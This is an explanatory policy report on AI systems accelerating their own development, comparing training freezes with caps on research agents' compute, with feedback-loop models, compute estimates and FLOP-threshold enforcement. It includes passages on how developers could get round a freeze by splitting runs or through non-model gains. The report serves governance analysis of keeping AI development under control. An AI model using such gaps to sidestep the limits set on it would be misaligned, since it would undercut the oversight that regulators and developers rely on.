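# Pausing AI-driven AI research: halting successor training runs or capping the compute of research agents

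## The research loop and the two places to interrupt it

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and suggest changes to training methods, and each better model can take over more of that work. A government or company that wants to keep AI from speeding up its own development in this way can either stop the training of better models or limit how much research the existing ones do.

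A training freeze halts training runs above a set threshold of compute (computing power) or capability. It is meant to prevent successor models, which are models produced by new training runs that are more capable than those the developer already has. An agent-compute cap limits the research itself by restricting how much compute a developer's internal research agents may use. Research agents are AI systems that carry out research or engineering tasks, such as writing code or running experiments.

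In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of a few paragraphs. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, and that both companies welcomed the idea. The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and they did not name a specific measure.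 The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reviewed the statement in August 2026 and found "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. The word could cover both a training freeze and a cap on research agents' compute, which act on different parts of a developer's work.

### Four uses of compute

A developer uses its chips for training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference runs the model to produce output without changing the weights. Research and serving customers both require training and inference, so it is more useful here to divide chip use by purpose than by technique.

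| Use of compute | What the chips do | Measure aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Produce the weights of a model the developer releases | Training freeze |
| Experiments | Carry out trial runs and tests whose weights do not go into a released model | Neither |
| Research agents | Run existing models on the developer's own research (inference) | Agent-compute cap |
| External inference | Run models for paying customers and other outside users | Neither |

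The rows overlap in practice. A research agent that launches an experiment uses agent inference while it writes the code and experiment compute while the code runs. A training run can also include a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer uses the scored attempts to update the weights.

Outsiders know the size of the four shares only roughly. Most discussions start from a 2024 estimate for OpenAI by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. By that estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute that year and about $2 billion on inference. Only about $500 million, roughly 10 percent of the R&D figure, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest of the R&D money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased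 models.

These figures are partly estimates. Epoch AI took the totals from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. The documents gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research bill spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the $1 billion. It had no reported cost for the final training runs, so it estimated the cost from the hardware. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the set, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

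Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The two companies spent far less on R&D compute, $141 million and $216 million against OpenAI's $5 billion, so the small share for final runs does not depend on OpenAI's size. MiniMax's higher share rests heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo models. Excluding Hailuo's training runs lowers the share to about 12 percent, but this understates the true figure because Hailuo's research costs stay in the total. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final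 runs do, through waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending.

None of these estimates lists spending on research agents separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no data on the share of research spending that goes to agents' inference, though OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The 10 percent figure therefore dates from when the company was much smaller and made little use of research agents, and a regulator would need newer numbers before basing a rule on this share.

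### How the loop works

Cunningham and colleagues also formally model how these uses feed one another. The lead author works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and most of the others are academic economists. Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed, A doubles. By one simple measure, the training compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text, A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

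Algorithmic efficiency and training compute (T) together determine the capability (C) of the model that comes out of a run. That capability then goes back into research. Human labor (L), experiment compute (E), agents' inference compute (K) and the capability of the models the agents run on all contribute to new algorithmic improvements, which the authors write as Ȧ, the rate at which A rises. In short form:

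A and T → C

C, L, E and K → Ȧ

Ȧ adds to A, and the cycle starts again.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in terms of staffing. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better systems.

Most technologies feed back on themselves to some degree. Better chips run better chip-design software, but nobody expects this to cause runaway progress in chip design. The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback, which economists express through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one percent more experiment compute raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 percent, the elasticity is 0.3. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes.

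The model contains two loops. In the self-loop, past discoveries affect the rate of new ones directly (A → Ȧ). They can help, because researchers build on them, or they can hinder, because the easy ideas have gone. In the core loop, better algorithms produce a more capable model, and the more capable model finds improvements faster (A → C → Ȧ). Progress accelerates on its own when the two strengths add up to more than one:

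ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here ε(Ȧ, A) is the strength of the self-loop, which is how much faster or slower new improvements arrive when algorithms are already one percent better. The term ε(C, A) is how much capability rises when algorithms get one percent better, and ε(Ȧ, C) is how much the rate of discovery rises when capability increases by one percent. Multiplying these last two terms gives the strength of the core loop.

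The threshold is one because the test is whether the growth rate rises or falls. Suppose the self-loop and the core loop each have a strength of 0.4. The sum is 0.8, so algorithms improve by a smaller percentage each year unless the developer keeps adding staff and chips. If better agents raise the core loop to 0.7, the sum is 1.1, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than the one before, even with the same staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the self-loop alone falls well short of one, and steady progress has required more and more researchers.

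This kind of acceleration may not last, because the elasticities can change. A shortage of any one input weakens the core loop if the others cannot replace it. For example, agents with no chips for experiments can only propose ideas. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Chan and colleagues add that some steps take a fixed amount of time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more.

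### How strong the loop is today

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine labor, experiment compute and agents' inference into one quantity, research effort, and rearrange the inequality so that the product of three factors must exceed 1. The first factor is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the data they use, efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set this factor at 1.

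Another factor is the gain in capability from better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, the score has risen by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute (6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute), and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

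The remaining factor is the extra research effort that one more ECI point brings. The paper has almost no direct evidence on this, so it calculates how large the factor would have to be. The result is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

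For comparison, they roughly estimate how much productivity has risen per point so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, when studies found no clear productivity gain from AI in software engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey for the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) of Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is less than the 15 percent required.

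The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the gap between 9 and 15 percent deserves little weight. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it rests on engineers' reports about themselves, and faster engineers do not speed up all of research in proportion. The survey and the 16 points also belong to different models. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which, the authors say, the value of a point was probably rising. The threshold also depends on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, with wide margins of error and with labor as the only input. Using 1.5 instead of 1 lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 10.

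Newer evidence points to a stronger loop. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how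 much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' labor. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Part of the growth in capability comes from training compute, which did not speed up, so algorithmic progress must have gone two to three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute as well as labor. If the two matter equally, labor must have sped up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the pace rises, so her very uncertain guess is about ten times today. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about twelve times in informal polls, which METR treats as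 very weak evidence.

METR's result still does not show that the condition holds. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue with no growth in staff or compute, but METR ruled out only a faster build-up of training compute at Anthropic, which leaves the ordinary build-up in place. If the two loops add up to less than one, holding staff and compute constant would be enough to make progress fade. If they add up to more than one, it would only delay an acceleration, and a regulator would have to weaken or break the loop to prevent it.

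### Where each measure cuts

A training freeze breaks the arrow from A to C. Researchers and their agents can keep finding better methods and raising algorithmic efficiency, but no new run turns those methods into a more capable model. In the terms of the condition, ε(C, A) drops to zero, and so does the whole core loop, however good the agents are at research. The self-loop continues, as does all the research that people and existing models can do. The gains accumulate and take effect when training resumes.

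Holding training compute (T) constant would do much less. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration already assumes a fixed T. A developer that repeats the same amount of training with better algorithms still gets a better model. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one reason a fixed T might limit progress anyway, which is that past algorithmic advances have often helped mainly in large training runs. In an extreme version of this, C = min(A, T) × T, better algorithms (A) raise capability (C) only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. The researchers add that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected ever larger runs, and that under a lasting limit they could look for methods that suit small ones.

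An agent-compute cap acts on the other half of the core loop, the arrow from C back to Ȧ. It limits K but not training, experiments or human staff. The cap weakens this arrow but doesn't remove it, because the developer can still train successors, and agents running on a better model do more with the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe agents' effective labor as the product of inference compute and a quality factor that rises with capability. The 2023 estimates they draw on imply that one additional ECI point raises effective labor about as much as 16 to 35 percent more inference compute would.

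A compute cap set below current use slows research on the day it begins, while a freeze on successor training slows it only from the point when the next model would have been put to use in research.

"Freezing" training means stopping it, but "freezing" research agents' compute usually means holding it at a set level, such as the amount in use when the rule starts. Agents under such a freeze keep working around the clock. Only a cap of zero would stop their work as a training freeze stops training. It would ban research agents altogether and break the arrow from C to Ȧ, leaving human researchers to find the improvements alone.

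## What a training freeze stops and what continues

During a training freeze, a developer keeps its current research agents but does not get better ones. How much a freeze achieves depends on how much progress the developer can make with the models it already has, and on how much of that work is useful once training resumes.

### The case for halting training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has drafted a treaty for such a freeze. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above a compute threshold and leave existing models in use. They think AI systems that can do AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and that nobody knows how to make such AI safe.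 They therefore want the halt to come before any system can automate AI research. They say it would have to bind every country, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would block large training runs anywhere in the world. Its main argument for acting at the training stage is that tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to look for, and by then the model exists. A limit on training compute applies before the capability appears. This timing matters even more when AI does the research, because a developer can use a model that nobody outside has tested yet to help build its successor.

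Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al. both acknowledge that a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms become more efficient. Suppose the threshold allows runs with one hundredth of the compute used to train the best existing model. If efficiency triples every year, a permitted run matches that model after a little over four years. If it rises tenfold every year, this takes two years. After that, permitted runs can produce successors, and AI systems can again help build their own replacements. Al Ramiah et al. would have an expert panel revise the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Scher et al., who are among the strongest advocates of a halt, would go further and restrict research on the algorithms themselves.

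### More from the same weights

A developer can also improve its agents without training a successor. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), call this a "non-model gain" in *Position* and distinguish three types. Inference gain comes from using more compute on each task. Systems gain comes from what developers build around a model, such as tools, prompts and scaffolds (software that lets a model call tools, check its work or split a job among several copies). Asset gain comes from restricted resources, such as classified data or military hardware. The group's main worry is that safety tests before release miss what users later get a model to do. The same gains would raise the output of research agents during a freeze, though asset gain matters less here unless a government runs the research.

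Google DeepMind's Big Sleep is an example of a systems gain. It connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Some systems gains do involve training, as Goemans and colleagues include fine-tuning a model for a narrow use. A freeze with a compute threshold would normally allow fine-tuning, because it needs far less compute than training a new frontier model.

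Using more compute at inference can narrow the performance gap between models of very different sizes. With a technique that generates many answers and repeatedly merges them, the small open model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

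*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute on a task improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per logarithmic unit of training compute, this improvement equals 7 to 15 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score normally rises 14 to 15 points a year. Ten times more inference compute could therefore replace between half and all of the progress lost in a one-year freeze.

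Using ten times more compute per task means the same chips can do only a tenth as many tasks. Ord notes that performance often plateaus after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and that extra thinking helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The estimate dates from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length, so current models may already have part of the gain.

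Non-model gains also depend on earlier training. Goemans and colleagues point out that older models gained little from extra inference until reinforcement learning trained them to use it. They also expect complex multi-agent systems to produce larger gains when the underlying model is stronger. A frozen model therefore limits what a developer can build around it, though nobody knows where that limit is.

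One technique would train the gains from longer thinking into a model's weights. The developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new version to give the same answers without the long thinking, and repeats the process with the new version. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The trained network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, without any search through future moves. Ord considers it unclear whether the method works for language models, and had seen no laboratory succeed with it by October 2025. If it does work, each round could take much less time than a large pre-training run. A freeze that checked each run separately against a threshold could allow a developer to build a successor through a series of small runs.

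### Cheaper inference

More efficient inference lets the developer run more agents on the same chips, or have each agent think more, and the agents can do much of the efficiency work themselves. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT‑5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, improved the software that runs it. Sol rewrote the kernels, the low-level code that carries out the model's mathematics on the chips. This and Sol's other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20 percent, so the same money buys 25 percent more output.

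Sol also improved its draft model, a small model that proposes the next few tokens (pieces of text) for the large model to check all at once. When the large model accepts the proposals, it saves several slow steps. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's architecture, launched its training and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. This made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. These are the company's own figures, given without a starting date or baseline. If the two gains are separate and multiply, the same hardware yields up to about 1.4 times as much output. A training freeze would have stopped none of this work, not even the draft model's training, because a draft model is much weaker than the model it serves and so is not a successor.

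Over longer periods the gains are larger. By one estimate, based on the prices of open models, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test falls by a factor of 3.2 a year after adjusting for better hardware. This presumably includes gains from new, smaller models that reach the old score, and a freeze would allow developers to train those only below its threshold. The world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. A developer that kept pace with both trends would have about ten times as much effective inference compute after a year, enough for the same number of agents to do ten times as much thinking per task.

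Cunningham and colleagues treat inference efficiency as a second line of research with its own feedback loop. More efficient inference means more effective compute for agents, and the agents use it to find further savings. A freeze leaves this loop in place. If I is inference efficiency, İ the rate at which it rises, and M the effective inference compute (efficiency times the compute itself), a freeze that fully cuts the link from algorithms to better models reduces the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to:

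ε(İ, I) + ε(İ, M) > 1

The first term is a self-loop like the one in training research, and the second is the effect of having more agent labor of the same quality. The authors assume in their calculations that the sum is below one. They also cite a METR test that suggests diminishing returns to agents' labor. In the test, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for speed contests. They found savings cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR roughly estimates that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each further one percent of speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on a single task, but it fits the idea that agents of a given quality quickly use up the improvements within their reach, and a freeze keeps their quality where it is.

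### When efficiency alone can sustain acceleration

Most models of the loop count research labor in one unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), GovAI researcher Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, with people doing the rest, and efficiency is AI's research output per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do.

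The tasks depend on one another, so an abundance of work on some cannot fully make up for a shortage on others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. If L is human research labor and α is the share of tasks AI can do, research output R has a ceiling however many agents the developer runs:

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Suppose a freeze begins when AI can do half of the tasks, and the agents' total labor at that point equals that of the human staff. The model then gives the following output:

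| Agents' labor, as a multiple of human labor | Research output, as a multiple of what people would produce alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 |

Tripling the agents' labor, about what a year of cheaper inference provides, speeds up research by nearly 60 percent. Further increases add less and less, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. The maximum output depends heavily on how easily tasks can replace one another (σ) and on when the freeze begins. If they cannot replace one another at all (σ = 0), output can at most double. If AI can already do 90 percent of the tasks when the freeze begins, the maximum at the central σ is more than 360 times what people would produce alone, and a one-year freeze would end long before research came near it.

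In this model, progress can keep accelerating on its own only if efficiency and capability both rise fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a return, with 1 as the threshold. The return to efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The return to capability is the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles for the same increase in effort. If a freeze holds the share of automated tasks constant, the ceiling stops rising, so the return to capability is zero and efficiency alone cannot keep progress accelerating. This is the best formal support for a training freeze in the literature on the loop.

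The argument holds only if the share of automated tasks stays nearly constant, and non-model gains could raise it. Tadepalli estimates this share from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Under the central assumptions the return to capability is 3.45, so a freeze would have to remove more than 70 percent of that return to bring it below 1. With research staff growing at its recent pace, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration would still hold if better scaffolds and longer thinking lengthened the frozen models' time horizon by about 29 percent a year. All software progress together, including better training methods, has recently lengthened it by roughly 140 percent a year. A 29 percent gain seems easily achievable for one year, but self-sustaining acceleration would need such gains to continue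 year after year on the same weights, and the plateaus that Ord describes make that doubtful.

Tadepalli instead recommends slowing efficiency improvements. The central estimate of efficiency's return is only 1.07, so lowering it by about 6 percent would prevent self-sustaining acceleration however fast capability rises. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. Efficiency would also be much harder to regulate than training runs, which are few and large, because it comes from many small changes like the ones Sol made. Most of these changes also make the product cheaper for customers.

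The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could slow research further. In the model, people also always do some of the tasks. If AI could do all the tasks before the freeze began, there would be no ceiling, and only the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would limit efficiency. This supports the MIRI group's insistence on halting early. A freeze after research is fully automated would still keep the agents from getting more capable, but the need for human work would no longer slow research.

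### Progress stored during the freeze

The first large run after a freeze can use all the better training methods found in the meantime. Two numbers that Cunningham and colleagues use give an estimate of this stored progress. If efficiency rises by some factor during the freeze, the stored gain in ECI points is about 6.5 times the natural logarithm of that factor. They collect several estimates of the yearly rise, which give these results for a twelve-month freeze:

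| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | ECI points stored in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training | 7.1 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 8.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 15.0 |

A normal year brings 14 to 15 points, so between half and all of a year's progress would be available when the freeze ends. Twice as much would accumulate during a two-year freeze if research continued at the same pace.

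The upper figure is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year, which at 6.5 points per logarithmic unit accounts for 9 to 10.5 points of a normal year. That leaves only 3.5 to 6 points for better algorithms, equivalent to a 1.7- to 2.5-fold rise in efficiency. The tenfold estimate could still be right if training compute has grown much more slowly recently. Data since 2024 are scarce, and Ord thinks pre-training growth has slowed. Even so, about 7 points is a better guess than 15.

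All of these rates also come from years when developers kept using better models for research. During a freeze the agents stay the same, so efficiency would probably rise more slowly than it would without one. The more that better models speed up research, the larger the share of progress that a freeze prevents rather than postpones.

Another reason to expect less is that some methods work well only in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found pre-training efficiency rising about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A year's freeze would store 6 points at the higher rate but only 2.6 at the lower. During a freeze, researchers can test ideas only in runs below the threshold, so they may discard a method that would have worked in a large run or keep one that later fails there. The first run after the freeze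 would also combine a year of changes that nobody had tried together at full size, so a careful developer might want to test them in a few intermediate runs first.

A fixed threshold also stays effective longer if efficiency gains depend on scale. If efficiency in small runs grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a permitted run with one hundredth of the frontier's compute needs more than eleven years to match the frozen frontier, instead of four. If a long freeze led researchers to work on methods that suit small runs, the threshold would become ineffective sooner, and less of the progress would be delayed until the freeze ended.

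Growth in the chip stock can make up for most or all of the progress a freeze holds back. If the first run after a twelve-month freeze uses 3.3 times as much compute as the last one before it, in line with the growth of the world's chips, the extra compute alone adds almost 8 points. A tripling of efficiency adds another 7, so the developer gains about 15 points and returns to its old trend. If efficiency improves only 1.5 times, the small-scale rate, the developer still gains more than 10 points, or around 70 percent of what the freeze held back. A twelve-month freeze that doesn't restrict chip production or small experiments therefore mostly delays progress, though it still gives a government or company a year in which no more capable model exists.

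The return to trend would also be sudden. Fifteen points is nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which took Anthropic more than a year and several releases to close. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden capability increases leave less time to put safeguards in place. A regulator could spread out the increase by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps when the freeze ends.

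### Whether retraining slows the loop

Even without a freeze, AI-driven AI research has to wait for training runs that can take months. If that wait were enough to prevent an acceleration, a freeze would add little. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, examines whether the wait would be enough in a future where AI has fully automated AI research. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

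The paper concludes that retraining slows the acceleration but does not stop it. Developers can use better algorithms to shorten runs as well as to improve models. If efficiency triples, a run that took 100 days reaches the same capability in about 33 days on the same chips. As progress speeds up, runs can therefore get shorter, which reduces the delay from retraining.

Forethought also simulated the process in a spreadsheet. If the initial training run lasts 100 days, the acceleration takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than 10 months unless the assumptions are very extreme. If the initial run lasts 30 days, the acceleration takes about twice as long as without retraining, and lasts more than 7 months. A simpler theoretical analysis predicted smaller delays because it assumed that training runs would already be very short at the point where the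 simulation starts.

By this reasoning, a rule that only lengthened each run, or required a wait between runs, would slow the loop without breaking it. A freeze prevents the next generation while it lasts. After the freeze ends, the first successor still takes time to train, but less than it used to. After a year in which efficiency tripled and the developer's number of chips grew 3.3 times, the 100-day run would need about ten days to reach the old frontier, provided that the developer could use all the new chips at once and the new methods worked at that scale.

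## Measuring a training freeze

To enforce a training freeze, a regulator needs a number that separates forbidden runs from permitted ones. Most laws and proposals use a run's total compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a chip performs). Developers plan a large run's compute in advance, so a regulator can ask for the figure before a successor exists.

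### Counting a run's compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate it. One works from the design of the model. For a dense language model, which uses all of its parameters for every token it reads, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is roughly C = 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to calculate how to change the weights. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for these models P counts only the parameters used per token.

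The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each, U the share of that speed the developer achieves (utilization) and L the length of the run in seconds. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (about that of an Nvidia H100), performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 7 hours, 10^25 in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29 days.

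An inspector with access to the data center could check the number of chips and the hours they ran, but would depend on the developer's records for the rest. Without the utilization figure, the inspector could only calculate an upper limit by assuming the chips ran at full speed. At that speed, the same cluster would reach 10^26 in less than 12 days.

The Commission accepts either method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. That tolerance is reasonable for a reporting duty, but under a ban it would let a developer declare a run just below the limit and end up almost 30 percent above it. A regulator would have to set the limit lower to allow for the error.

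### What the thresholds trigger

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It requires developers to publish a report when they release such a model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

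New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments dropped this ban. Large developers must still file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but neither requirement limits how much they train.

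These laws therefore impose duties on developers but do not halt any training run. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add an emergency shutdown authority, though thezvi had not yet read the full bill.

Bans on large training runs exist only as proposals. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring starting at 10^22 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, written for the Future of Life Institute, give a ban above 10^27 FLOP as an example.

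| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Time to reach it on the example cluster | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposal, lower threshold | 10^22 | 4 minutes | Approval and monitoring |
| Treaty proposal, upper threshold | 10^24 | 7 hours | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3 days | Duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 29 days | Duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | 29 days | Duties |
| Aguirre's example | 10^27 | 289 days | Ban |

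A freeze would have to require permission in advance, unlike the EU's rules. Providers in the EU must estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The example cluster performs almost 5 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, so the run could already be far past the threshold when the notice arrives. That delay matters little for the EU's purposes, because the duties it imposes continue for the life of the model.

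A low threshold is also harder to enforce. The example cluster can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy it for more than nine months, while a run of 10^24 would take less than nine hours. Inspectors who only count chips could not rule out the smaller run, so they would need to know what the chips are doing.

Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors physical access to the chips to check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this checking. The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22.

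### Splitting a run and retraining an old model

If a regulator checks each run separately, a developer can stop just below the threshold, save the weights and start a "new" run from them. Ten runs of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP would put 9 × 10^24 into a single model. Existing rules deal with this by adding up the compute behind a model, but they differ on what belongs in the total:

| Compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Aguirre's proposal |
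|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training of other weights merged into the model | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training the larger model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned | Counts |
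| Experiments that inform the run only through people | Does not count | Not mentioned | Does not count |

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as work on the same model. The guidelines also count merged weights, so a developer can't avoid the count by training parts of a model side by side and combining them. But models that work together without sharing weights still have separate compute totals. For example, a developer could train one model for programming and another for mathematics, and use ordinary software to pass tasks between them.

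Under cumulative counting, the best models in use when a freeze begins are already above the threshold, so any further training would break the rule, even training meant only to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. But exempting all further training would open a large gap. A measure of pre-training quality that OpenAI published in late 2026 hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

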